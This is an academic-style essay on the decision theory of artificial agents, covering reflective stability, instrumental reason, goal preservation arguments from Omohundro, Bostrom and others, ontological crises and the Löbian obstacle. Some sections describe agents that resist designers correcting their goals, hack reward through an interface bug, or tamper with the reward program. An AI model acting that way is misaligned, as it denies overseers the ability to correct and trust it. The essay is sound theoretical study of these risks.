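Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, given the chance to modify itself or build a successor, it will create only agents that think similarly in that respect. A satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected utility is high enough, is not reflectively stable. It would approve of building another satisficer, so Yudkowsky calls it reflectively consistent, but it might also approve of building a maximiser, whose results would be good enough too. A causal decision theorist that expects Newcomb problems is not even reflectively consistent, since it has reason to replace its way of deciding with one that gets it more money, even though its goal of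 getting money stays the same.

Newcomb's problem is also a problem for evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million. Skyrms imagines that the experimenter first offers this agent a free look into the opaque box, and warns that the predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. The agent knows that if it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees. Looking is therefore evidence that the box is empty, so the agent refuses free information. Good's theorem fails for evidential decision theory, although Skyrms shows that it holds for causal decision theory.

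### Korsgaard on taking the means

All these agents take the means to their ends, such as looking in boxes to get paperclips or rewriting their programs to get money. According to the instrumental principle, one ought to take the means to one's ends. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (1997) asks why anyone ought to do so.

*Circularity, Naturalism, and Desire-Based Reasons* (Tanyi, 2017) reconstructs Korsgaard's argument that a further desire to take the means to our ends can't explain why we have reason to take them. Suppose a man wants to be healthy and knows that he has to exercise, but sees no reason to do it. We point out that he also wants to take the means to his ends, and that exercising would satisfy this desire. But this gives him a reason to exercise only if he ought to take the means to what he wants, which is the principle he doubts. The extra desire is like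 Achilles's extra premise, because someone still has to apply it.

Korsgaard mainly argues against philosophers she calls dogmatic rationalists, who hold that the principle is an eternal truth about what we have reason to do. The man can accept that the principle is true and still ask why he should apply it.

The kind of dynamic Yudkowsky describes would get the man out of his chair, but Korsgaard would not count this as an answer. She accepts that people can be conditioned to always take the means to their ends. But on her view, a rational agent is moved by its own recognition that the means serve the end and that it therefore has a reason to act. The robot arm's planner connects movements with a target but does not recognize that connection as a reason. The recognition Korsgaard requires is different from feeling, and a machine might conceivably have it without feeling anything.

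She also objects that Hume's followers leave no room for error, and that a principle nobody can violate cannot guide anyone. Tanyi thinks others have answered this objection, and one possible answer comes from machines. If someone crosses the arm's motor wires, the arm will move right when its planner selects a movement to the left. The arm has then failed to take the means its own planner selected. Korsgaard could accept that this is a malfunction and still ask what reason the arm has to avoid malfunctions.

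She herself concludes that the principle's authority comes from the agent's autonomy, and that we can be required to take the means to our ends only if some ends are themselves required. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, likewise denies that we are genuinely required to take the means to ends we merely happen to desire. If they are right, a machine that merely happens to want paperclips is not required to make them efficiently. Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, argues from Hume's side and goes further, denying that there is any instrumental norm independent of our desires. None of these conclusions would change the machine's behaviour, because a paperclip maximiser looks in the box only because its program selects the act with the highest expected number of paperclips, whether or not it ought to.

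Peter Railton tries to stop the questioning before it begins. According to Tanyi, he holds that people mostly rely on their senses, memory and thinking without first judging them reliable, and that this default trust justifies acting until something goes wrong. Tanyi replies, following T. M. Scanlon, that this trust rests on standing judgements about what counts as good evidence or a good reason. We rarely think about these judgements, but we can still ask what justifies them.

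### Whether the circle is vicious

An agent has to use reasoning to check whether its reasoning is any good. In his 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky argues that we should examine our ways of thinking with the best thinking we have, since the only alternative is to stop thinking.

An agent can use its own reasoning to find faults in that reasoning, even though this is circular, because the reasoning can fail its own test. A causal decision theorist, for example, calculates that its procedure will cost it $979,000. A person can likewise use her memory to check her memory, as when she remembers writing down a date and then finds a different one in her diary. Asking a man whether he is honest is not a test of this kind, because a dishonest man will also say yes.

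This circularity is vicious if passing the test is supposed to prove that the reasoning is correct. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes cases in which a machine could have either of two properties and would want to keep whichever one it had. A machine with either property would pass its own test, so passing cannot show which property is better. Passing also wouldn't satisfy Korsgaard, since an agent that finds no fault with its procedure by its own standards may still lack any reason to have those standards.

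Yudkowsky's 2008 essay gives the extreme example of a mind that believes that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. After breaking a hundred cups by moving too fast, a robot arm that reasoned this way would conclude that its next fast movement was very likely to be safe. If an engineer pointed out that this way of predicting had failed a hundred times, the arm would infer that the method was about to start working.

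## Whether a rational agent keeps its terminal goal

The causal decision theorist that rewrote its program before meeting the predictor changed how it made decisions, but it still wanted money. An agent that can rewrite its program in this way could also change what it wants. For example, a paperclip maximiser could replace its goal with one that any state of the world would satisfy.

Omohundro and Bostrom argue that a rational agent would normally keep its terminal goal and try to stop others from changing it. If they are right, a capable machine that starts with a bad goal will keep it and resist its designers' attempts to correct it.

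### The argument for goal preservation

A paperclip maximiser has a reason to prevent its goal from being changed to making staples. After the change it would make staples instead of paperclips, which is a worse outcome by its present goal. Bostrom calls the instrumental goal of preserving one's terminal goal "goal-content integrity". Omohundro counts it among the basic drives of advanced AI systems, meaning tendencies that a system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

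The agent can protect its goal without being attached to it, because losing the goal would mean fewer paperclips, just as losing its supply of wire would. The argument therefore applies only to terminal goals. An agent will readily drop an instrumental goal, such as buying from a particular wire supplier, when it learns of a better way to achieve its terminal goal.

Bostrom thinks the instrumental goal of preserving one's terminal goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival, especially for software. If a program designed to make paperclips has copied itself onto a hundred machines, stopping one copy does little harm to that goal as long as the others still pursue it. But if all hundred copies survive and switch to making staples, none of them still pursues the original goal.

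Other considerations can still outweigh an agent's reason to protect its goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to make 90 more paperclips, but there is a 5 per cent chance that a fault will replace its goal with one that leads to none. A lock that prevents the fault saves 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 paperclips on average. The agent should install the lock if doing so means making four fewer paperclips, but not if it means making five fewer. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly separates the claim that something would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that they are likely to pursue it.

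### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom describes four kinds of situation in which an agent may deliberately change its own terminal goal. One arises when others can inspect that goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has enough wire to make 100 paperclips, and a supplier delivers wire on credit, but only to customers it can trust to repay. The agent could make 1,000 paperclips with the supplier's wire, or 800 if it spent time working off the debt. The supplier knows that a pure maximiser would never repay, so it would refuse credit. If the agent makes keeping its promises a terminal goal and lets the supplier check its program, it gets the wire and makes 800 paperclips.

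Others may prefer that the agent have certain goals, which can give it a reason to change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. Some agents have goals about their own goals, such as becoming motivated by compassion. A complicated goal may also take up too much memory. Suppose one clause of the agent's utility function has a one in a thousand chance of affecting a choice, and would then yield 100 more paperclips. Keeping the clause yields 0.1 paperclips on average. If the memory it occupies could be used to make one more paperclip, the agent should delete the clause.

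These exceptions follow from the same reasoning as the rule. In each case, the agent compares possible futures by its present goals and prefers the one in which it has a different goal.

People often seem happy to let their goals change. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to have a child and predicts that she will come to value the child for its own sake, although she may not particularly like children now. He suggests that she may already want to become someone who cares about a child in that way, or may want the experiences and social role of a parent. In either case, her present goals favour the change. He also allows that people may not know precisely what their goals are, or may want to make inconsistent goals more consistent.

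### Three ways to evaluate the future

Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent evaluates future outcomes by its current goal and correctly predicts what it would do with a different one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) tested these assumptions in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* by defining agents that lack one or both features. At each step in their model, an agent chooses both an action in the world and its next utility function. It can make any change at any time, which deliberately exaggerates what a real machine could do.

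Each agent gives a plan a value V by adding up the utilities it expects at each step, with later steps discounted by a factor γ. Here hₖ is everything that has happened up to step k, u₁ is the agent's present utility function, and uₖ is the one it will have at step k.

The hedonistic agent scores each step by the goal it will have at that step:

V = E[Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ × uₖ(hₖ)]

This agent gives the highest value to futures that it will score highly when they arrive. Despite its name, it does not have to feel pleasure.

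The ignorant agent and the realistic agent both score every step by their present goal:

V = E[Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ × u₁(hₖ)]

The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions, even if it changes its goal, whereas the realistic agent predicts that a new goal would lead it to act differently.

Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips a step for 10 steps, with no discounting. After the first step, it can adopt a new goal that scores 1,000 a step whatever happens. Everitt and colleagues keep utilities between 0 and 1, but dividing every utility here by 1,000 would meet that condition without changing any choice.

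If the hedonistic agent keeps its goal, it expects 10 × 10 = 100. If it switches, it expects 10 from the first step and 9 × 1,000 from the rest, a total of 9,010, so it switches.

The ignorant agent expects to make 100 paperclips whether it keeps its goal or switches, because it assumes that it will go on making paperclips either way. It is therefore indifferent. If it happens to switch, it will have no further reason to make paperclips and may stop after the first 10.

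The realistic agent foresees this. It expects 100 paperclips if it keeps its goal and 10 if it switches, so it keeps the goal.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 9,010 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Either |
| Realistic | 100 | 10 | Keeps |

The realistic agent's figure of 10 assumes that an agent with the new goal makes no paperclips. It might make some by chance, because the new goal would make it indifferent between all actions. If it made half as many as before, switching would be worth 10 + 45 = 55, which is still less than 100.

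The robot arm is most like the ignorant agent. Its planner evaluates only movements, so the arm has no reason to guard the file that holds the photograph.

### The theorems and their limits

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than adopt a utility function that scores every history 1. Its value is then 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, which is 10 when γ is 0.9. They also prove that, for an ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent have the same value, and that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will later adopt only policies that also act optimally by its original utility function.

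The third result improves on earlier work by Bill Hibbard, who showed that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. That is weak reassurance, since it is also true of the ignorant agent, which may or may not keep its goal. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent leaves the agent unmodified, however it breaks ties.

The theorem guarantees only how the agent acts, though, so a realistic agent could swap its goal for a different one that led to equally good actions in every situation it would reach. For example, if it will never take a cup to the basement, it loses nothing by adopting a goal that would make it smash cups there. Bostrom's point about memory also applies here, since the agent would have a reason to switch if storing the original goal took even slightly more memory than storing its replacement.

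The model also assumes that the agent's utility and observations do not depend on whether it has modified itself, which excludes all of Bostrom's exceptions. An agent whose utility function ignores its own goals cannot want to become compassionate. Nobody in its environment can reward it for having a different goal, because the environment responds only to its actions in the world. Storing goals also uses no scarce memory. The theorem therefore covers the case where a goal matters only through the actions it leads to.

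Everitt and colleagues think that designers could easily build a hedonistic agent by accident, because reinforcement learning often aims for a high score at every step. They describe a chess program that types its moves into a text interface and gets a reward that depends partly on winning. The program discovers that a bug in the interface lets it type a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. If it is hedonistic, it uses the command and then only needs to keep anyone from undoing the change. In the worst case, it becomes a "survival agent", whose only goal is to keep operating and which may be hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to being switched off.

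A realistic chess program does not use the command that would change its utility function, since it would win fewer games afterward. But it might still tamper with the chessboard program to get the reward without winning. Its utility function refers to the reward it receives, and tampering would increase that reward without changing the function. An agent can therefore keep its goal and still fail to play chess as its designer expected.

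Everitt and colleagues list further drawbacks of realistic agents. If the designers specify the wrong goal, the agent will resist correction. If they build it to refine its goal as it learns, it may modify itself to stop learning, since a future self that keeps its present goal would serve that goal better. It may also stop itself from trying unfamiliar actions, even though trying them could have corrected a mistaken model of the world.

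Everitt and colleagues admit it is "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent does well by its original goal, because its value function measures exactly that. The theorem shows that an agent that judges the future this way will protect its goal's effects, but not that every agent with a goal judges the future this way, or that a rational agent has to.

### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that a rational agent has to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. The argument for goal preservation concerns only means-rationality, since it is supposed to cover agents with almost any goal, including goals that no reason supports.

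In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints half the wall on the first day and doesn't press the button. The next day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she leaves it half finished.

Southan and colleagues ask when Marian was irrational. On the first day she had the goal and was painting. On the second day she stopped painting, but by then she no longer had the goal, and means-rationality requires only that she take the means to goals she has. She never failed to achieve a goal she still had.

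The common "wide-scope" reading of the instrumental principle makes this argument more plausible. On this reading, the principle forbids only having a goal while not taking the necessary means, so an agent can comply by dropping the goal. For example, a man who wants to catch an early train but hates getting up can satisfy the principle by getting up or by ceasing to want to catch the train.

The obvious objection is that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted the wall to be blue and knew that it wouldn't be unless she pressed. Means-rationality concerns whether an agent takes the means to its end, and she failed to take a necessary one. That failure happened on the first day, although its effect was visible only on the second. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* supports part of this objection with the widely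 accepted principle that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Pressing the button promoted one of Marian's goals, so she had a reason to press it. But having a reason to press it is weaker than being required to, and Southan and colleagues deny only that she was required to.

They accept that agents should normally not deprive themselves of means they will need later. Marian would have been irrational to throw away her brushes on the first day, because she would have woken up wanting a blue wall and been unable to paint it. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because if she lets the goal lapse, she will not wake up with a goal that she is failing to achieve.

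This exception may be too broad. Suppose Marian knows that a gas leak will kill her overnight unless she closes a valve. If she leaves it open, she will have no unachieved goal in the morning either, because she will have no goals. If letting a goal lapse is never a failure of means-rationality, it is hard to see why letting oneself die would be. Southan and colleagues could accept this conclusion, but they would then also have to reject the usual argument that almost any agent has an instrumental reason to preserve itself.

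Southan and colleagues assume that the agent has no well-being, meaning that nothing can be good or bad for it. This assumption rules out another explanation of why people can be wrong to drop a goal. If a woman stops caring about her health, we may think she has made a mistake because she will be worse off, whatever she wants by then. An agent without well-being cannot make that mistake. Well-being might give other agents a reason to keep a goal, or to give up one that made them miserable, but Omohundro and Bostrom cannot rely on such reasons because their argument is supposed to cover machines that have no well-being.

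Defenders of the argument for goal preservation can't appeal to moral reasons either. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to murder people, and most of us find this obviously sensible. His belief that murder is wrong gives him a reason to refuse that a paperclip maximiser lacks. Southan and colleagues point out that the argument doesn't assume that there are moral facts, so its defenders can't use such cases to make it more plausible.

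But the assumption about well-being does not rebut the objection about the button, which depends only on what Marian wants when she decides. She could want a blue wall even if nothing were good or bad for her.

The two sides disagree about what it takes to satisfy a goal. If Marian's goal is that the wall be blue, a future with a half-painted wall falls short of it, whatever she wants by then. If her goal is only to avoid wanting a blue wall and not getting one, losing that desire is as good as painting the wall. In the paperclip example, an agent that counts paperclips gets 100 by keeping its goal and 10 by dropping it. An agent that counts the steps on which it has a paperclip goal and falls short gets zero either way, if its machinery works. If the machinery has even a small chance of breaking down, this second agent does better by dropping the goal at once.

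Most people who say that a machine has the goal of making paperclips mean that it judges outcomes by the number of paperclips. For such a machine, the objection to Southan and colleagues seems right, since dropping the goal is a poor way to achieve the goal it has when it decides. Their argument is more persuasive as a warning that having a goal does not by itself require an agent to care about what happens after the goal is gone. They claim only that dropping a goal is not irrational, which could be true even if machines hardly ever do it. A machine might keep its goal for reasons unrelated to means-rationality, for instance because its program cannot be edited.

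### Gallow on randomly chosen desires

One can ask how likely a rational agent is to preserve its goals, rather than whether rationality requires it to. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. He represents each possible set of desires as a utility function, picks one at random, and asks what Sia will do. If she has n options and her chance of choosing a particular one is greater than 1/n, he says that rationality biases her towards it.

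He finds a bias towards desire preservation, as Bostrom conjectured. He also finds biases towards options that leave less to chance and options that give the agent more choices later, but none towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

A simple case shows why an agent could be biased towards preserving its desires. Suppose Sia must choose between a red door and a blue one tomorrow, and tonight she can either keep her present desires or have them replaced at random. She will certainly choose the door she now prefers if she keeps her desires, but has only a 50% chance of choosing it if they are replaced. Unless she is indifferent between the doors or cares about the replacement itself, she should keep her desires.

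But a bias in Gallow's sense can be slight. If Sia has four options, a 30 per cent chance of choosing the one that preserves her desires counts as a bias, although she will probably do something else. Gallow also proves that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. So no act that makes a difference is right for every agent.

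In some situations, Sia even has to change her goal to pursue it. Gallow describes a case in which she repeatedly chooses between two buttons and wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing left makes her want only to press right as often as possible, and pressing right reverses the change. If she always presses the button she currently wants to press, she will alternate, pressing left five times in ten. To keep her present goal, she would have to never press left. This conflict cannot arise in Everitt and colleagues' model, where an agent can combine any action with any choice of its next goal, so Sia could press left and still want to press left afterward.

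Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that we should treat a machine's desires as random. He thinks it is fair to doubt this, since training a machine for a task may make it more likely to want to perform that task. If so, his result is a poor guide to how often the machines people build will preserve their goals. It shows only that rationality by itself makes a machine slightly more likely to do so.

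### Tarsney on power with a fixed goal

The philosopher Christian Tarsney formally analyses a related claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He mentions goal preservation as a proposed instrumental goal, with the example of a paperclip maximiser that turns into a minimiser, but his theorems are about power. In his simplest definition, one situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other offers, plus others. He proves that an agent with a randomly generated goal is then more likely to choose the situation with more power.

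Tarsney tentatively suggests treating every plausible convergent goal as a form of power or a contributor to it. Survival fits well, since a destroyed agent has no options. Goal preservation fits less well, because his theorems assume that agents are certain their utilities will not change. Suppose a paperclip maximiser can choose tonight between a factory that can make any number of paperclips up to 90 tomorrow and a sealed machine that will make exactly 20. The factory gives it more power. If the agent will still want paperclips tomorrow, it should choose the factory and make 90. If it will have become a minimiser, it should choose the sealed machine, because it would use the factory to make none. More power is therefore not always better for an agent that expects its goal to change. Because Tarsney's results assume a stable goal, they cannot prove that agents will keep one.

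His last theorem shows that even agents with fixed goals don't always agree about which situation is better. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first situation, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that finds only one outcome bad has a chance of 1 of a good outcome in the first situation and 5/6 in the second, so it prefers the first. An agent that finds only one outcome good has a chance of 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second, so it prefers the second.

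The same difference affects how much an agent stands to lose if its goal changes. Suppose each agent can choose freely among the four outcomes tomorrow, but someone may replace its goal tonight with one that is equally likely to favour any of them. If that happens, the agent that is easy to please still has a three in four chance of an outcome that is good by its original goal. The one that is hard to please has only a one in four chance, so it has three times as much to lose and a stronger reason to guard its goal.

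### What the agent's preferences range over

Machines that each make ten paperclips a day, and not as a means to anything else, can differ in whether they have reason to keep their terminal goals. One machine's goal is to maximize the number of paperclips over all time. If it can predict how a new goal would change its conduct, it will usually protect its current goal and prefer that any successor it builds share it. Another machine's goal is only to make as many paperclips as it can today. That goal gives it no reason to care which goal it has tomorrow, so it will accept a new one at midnight if the change doesn't reduce the number of paperclips it makes today.

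A third machine wants to score highly by whatever goal it has at the time, so it will switch to an easy goal as soon as it learns how. A fourth wants paperclips but also wants to become compassionate, and it may try to change its own goals even if this means fewer paperclips. Totschnig hopes a general AI would abandon any goal it judged worthless. A machine built to do this might give up paperclips if it read philosophy that convinced it making them was worthless.

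These machines all have terminal goals, and all of them can reason well. The axioms of expected utility don't rule out any of them, because the axioms don't specify which future states an agent's preferences must cover. Omohundro's argument works for the first machine because its current goal covers the later years in which it might have a different one.

As long as none of these machines can change its goal, they may all behave exactly the same way. An engineer who has only watched them make paperclips cannot tell which one will try to stop her when she opens the file that contains its goal.

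## Whether a goal survives a new world model or a successor

To preserve its goal, a paperclip maximiser has to know what preserving it would involve. This is easy if the goal is a file that nobody edits, but harder if the agent replaces the world model that gives the file its meaning or builds a more capable machine to continue its work.

An agent that is part of the world may have to both revise its world model and create a successor. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional theories treat an agent as if it stood outside its environment and could model every detail of it. A real agent's model has to fit inside the world it describes, so the model leaves things out, and the agent may later discover that one of them was important. A real agent is also a physical object that can alter or copy itself, so it has to reason about itself.

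### Temperature, atoms and phlogiston

An agent's ontology is the set of objects and states its model uses to describe the world. If the agent adopts a new ontology but its utility function still refers to the old one, the function has no values for the new states until someone translates it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

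His example is an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The goal is easy to specify, because temperature depends on how atoms move. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. A program that calculates temperature from a list of atoms and their speeds would no longer have that list.

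Physicists can still define temperature in quantum terms, so somebody could translate this agent's goal into those terms. Other goals may have no correct translation. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning wood releases a substance called phlogiston. Suppose an agent wants to keep as much phlogiston as possible inside a log, then learns that phlogiston does not exist. It might go on protecting the log from fire, since that is what its goal amounted to in practice, or it might conclude that it has nothing left to protect, and its old utility function does not favour either response.

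An agent can avoid the crisis if its utility depends only on what it perceives, as AIXI's does, because its sensors stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may manipulate the signal.

The robot arm's goal is a photograph, so an engineer can install a new world model and convert the same photograph into the new model's features. If she had kept only the old list of features, the new model could not use it. But the photograph specifies only how the scene should look, so the arm might meet its planner's criterion by holding a picture of a racked cup in front of its camera, without touching the cup.

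### De Blanc's map between ontologies

De Blanc proposes a way to translate the utility function automatically. He assumes both models have finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action x, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. A table Tˣ gives the probability of each next state after action x, and a table A gives the probability of each reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

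The method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, so φ(t | s) is the probability it assigns to old state t when given new state s. The utility of a new state is then an average over the old states:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U₀(t)

The method also needs a map in the other direction, which de Blanc writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. Together, the two maps should allow either model to simulate the other. For example, to predict the effect of moving right in the new model, we can translate the present state into the old model, move right there, and translate the result back. This should come close to the new model's own prediction. The models should also agree about sensor readings. The method therefore chooses the maps that minimise:

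Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero when they are identical. The formula above follows de Blanc's description in words, not his printed formula, which has an extra map in each sensor term. The extra map seems to be a mistake, because it would make the tables in his example the wrong sizes to multiply.

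He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. A computer search started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It got stuck at several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

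| Place in the new corridor | Place in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, so the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends, but the middle of the new corridor is recovered only 28 per cent of the time.

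### What the map can lose

Suppose instead that the agent wanted to stand in the third of the four places. The same map gives the new third place a utility of about 0.5 and the new fourth place a utility of 1, so the agent goes to the fourth. This is right if the agent wanted to be next to the right-hand end, but wrong if it wanted to be third from the left. Both descriptions picked out the same place in the old corridor, so the old utility function did not need to distinguish them, and the map does so by structure alone.

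De Blanc's method chooses φ without using the utility function, so the best map can lose what the agent valued. A robot might guard a vault that contains either an original painting or a perfect copy. It cannot distinguish the two with its sensors, and nothing it does turns one into the other. Its programmer assigns a utility of 1 to the original and 0 to the copy. If the new model has the same two states, a map that swaps them gets the same score as a map that does not, because both simulate the vault equally well. If the search finds the map that swaps them, the robot will value the copy.

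The method also assigns a utility to every new state, because φ always returns probabilities that add up to 1. It would therefore give the phlogiston agent a translated goal too, with no indication that the old goal referred to nothing.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to finite models with the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. People evidently manage to reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. For example, a woman who learns that her children are made of atoms still cares about them. De Blanc suggests finding out how people do this.

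Under Demski's proposal to assign utility to events, an agent would not have to find cups in a list of particles. But if the agent acquired a new vocabulary, it would still have to decide which new events counted as the cup being in the rack.

### States that depend on the goal

De Blanc's agent starts with a list of states, which a programmer then ranks. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue instead that an agent's states depend on its goal. Like Bowling and colleagues, they define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, which are histories of actions and observations. Distributions that the goal ranks equally belong to the same "telic state".

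Amir and colleagues draw on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who argued that we group objects under a concept because they serve the same purpose. A thirsty person may class very different objects as cups because she can drink from all of them. Similarly, if you can walk to a park by five routes and only want to get there, you can treat all five as one. If you also want coffee, you need to distinguish the two that pass a café.

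If agents represent the world this way, there is no goal-neutral list of states to attach a goal to and later move it from. When you start to want coffee, your goal and the way you divide up the routes change together. So when an agent rebuilds its picture of the world, it may be unclear whether it has kept its old goal or formed a similar new one.

This makes de Blanc's starting point look artificial, but it does not solve his problem. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent's model of its environment stays fixed, and they set aside how it acquires or updates one. Their formal definition also allows a goal to survive a change of model, because the goal ranks experiences without referring to hidden states. AIXI's goal survives for the same reason and has the same limitation, since a ranking of experiences cannot place the original painting above a copy that always produces the same observations.

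### Approving a successor

A builder can give its successor the same ontology and utility function, but it also needs a reason to believe that the successor will act well. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* introduces a 2013 draft in which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

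The agents in the draft act on mathematical proofs. Yudkowsky says this is very far from how a realistic AI would work, but he wanted a safeguard whose risk of failure did not build up with each self-modification. If each one had an independent one in a thousand chance of corrupting the goal, the goal would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand modifications. Proofs from true axioms add no such risk.

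Let G be the statement that the agent achieves its goal, and let T be its proof system, a set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. The agent takes an action b only if it can prove in T that b leads to G, written b → G. It is now considering a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The difficulty arises in five steps:

1. The agent cannot list the successor's future actions, because the successor will be more capable and will meet situations that the agent has not foreseen.
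2. It does know from the successor's program that the successor will take b only after proving b → G in T.
3. To approve the successor, the agent therefore has to infer b → G from the fact that T proves b → G. If □p means "T proves p", the agent needs T to prove □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action b that the successor might take.
4. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if T proves □p → p, then T also proves p.
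5. So if T supplies what the agent needs, T also proves b → G for every such b, including smashing the cup.

An agent with a sound proof system therefore cannot approve the successor in this way, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. An agent that could approve it would also have a "proof" that any action achieves its goal.

### Why Löb's theorem holds

Löb's proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself. Arithmetic allows us to construct ψ so that T proves it equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then p", or □ψ → p. The proof also uses three facts about □. If T proves something, T proves that it proves it. T knows that it can combine a proof of "if q, then r" with a proof of q to get a proof of r. And T proves □q → □□q for any q. Suppose that T also trusts itself about p, so it proves □p → p. Then:

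1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → p), from the way we constructed ψ.
2. T therefore proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □p), by the first two facts.
3. T proves □ψ → □□ψ, by the third fact, and so proves □ψ → □p.
4. Since T proves □p → p, it proves □ψ → p.
5. But □ψ → p is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
6. T therefore proves □ψ, and from steps 4 and 6 it proves p.

This argument applies whether or not p is true. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, gives the example of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If our proof system could prove the seemingly harmless claim that the conjecture is true if we can prove it, the system could also prove the conjecture itself, even if the conjecture were false. Critch proves a related theorem for proofs of limited length, so an agent cannot count on avoiding the problem by searching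 only for short proofs.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it "already knows the answer". This makes self-trust useless for approving a successor, because the agent wants the successor to work out things the agent has not.

The problem also affects some standard logics of knowledge and belief. In several of them, knowing p implies p, so the formula □p → p holds for every p. If such a logic also allows self-referring sentences, the six steps above prove every statement. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) concludes that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use a logic with this kind of problem and are unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the obstacle. It aims to give a defensible account of human-like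 knowledge and belief, so it does not by itself give an agent a rule for approving successors.

### Ways round the obstacle

An agent does not have to trust a successor whose proofs it can check. The successor could propose an action b with a proof that b leads to G, and a fixed verifier could check the proof before allowing the action. The verifier would then have its own proof of b → G, so it would not need to assume that T is sound. But the successor can act only as fast as the verifier can check its proofs, and replacing the verifier would again raise the problem of trusting a successor.

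In the comments on the announcement, Yudkowsky says that this division of labour would not work for agents that maximise expected utility. Learning more can turn a good bet into a bad one, although it cannot invalidate a valid proof. For example, a successor may find that a movement will probably put the cup in the rack, but that finding may no longer hold once the agent takes into account that the floor is wet.

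Another option is to give the successor a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can approve one that uses T₀, because it trusts a system other than its own. But the T₀ agent cannot approve another T₀ agent. An agent that started ten levels above T₀ could have ten generations of successors, each with a weaker proof system than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft shows technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but they write in the abstract that these only partly address the underlying puzzles. They also extend their formalism to partly unknown deterministic environments and, very crudely, to probability and expected utility.

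A third approach weakens what the agent claims about its proofs. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a predicate for assertibility, so that an agent can endorse a statement as assertible without first showing that everything it proves is true. This works best if the second agent may think but not act. For a machine that rewrites its own code, this could mean putting some parts of the code off limits. According to the paper, the problem becomes much harder if the second agent may act, which is usually the reason for building one.

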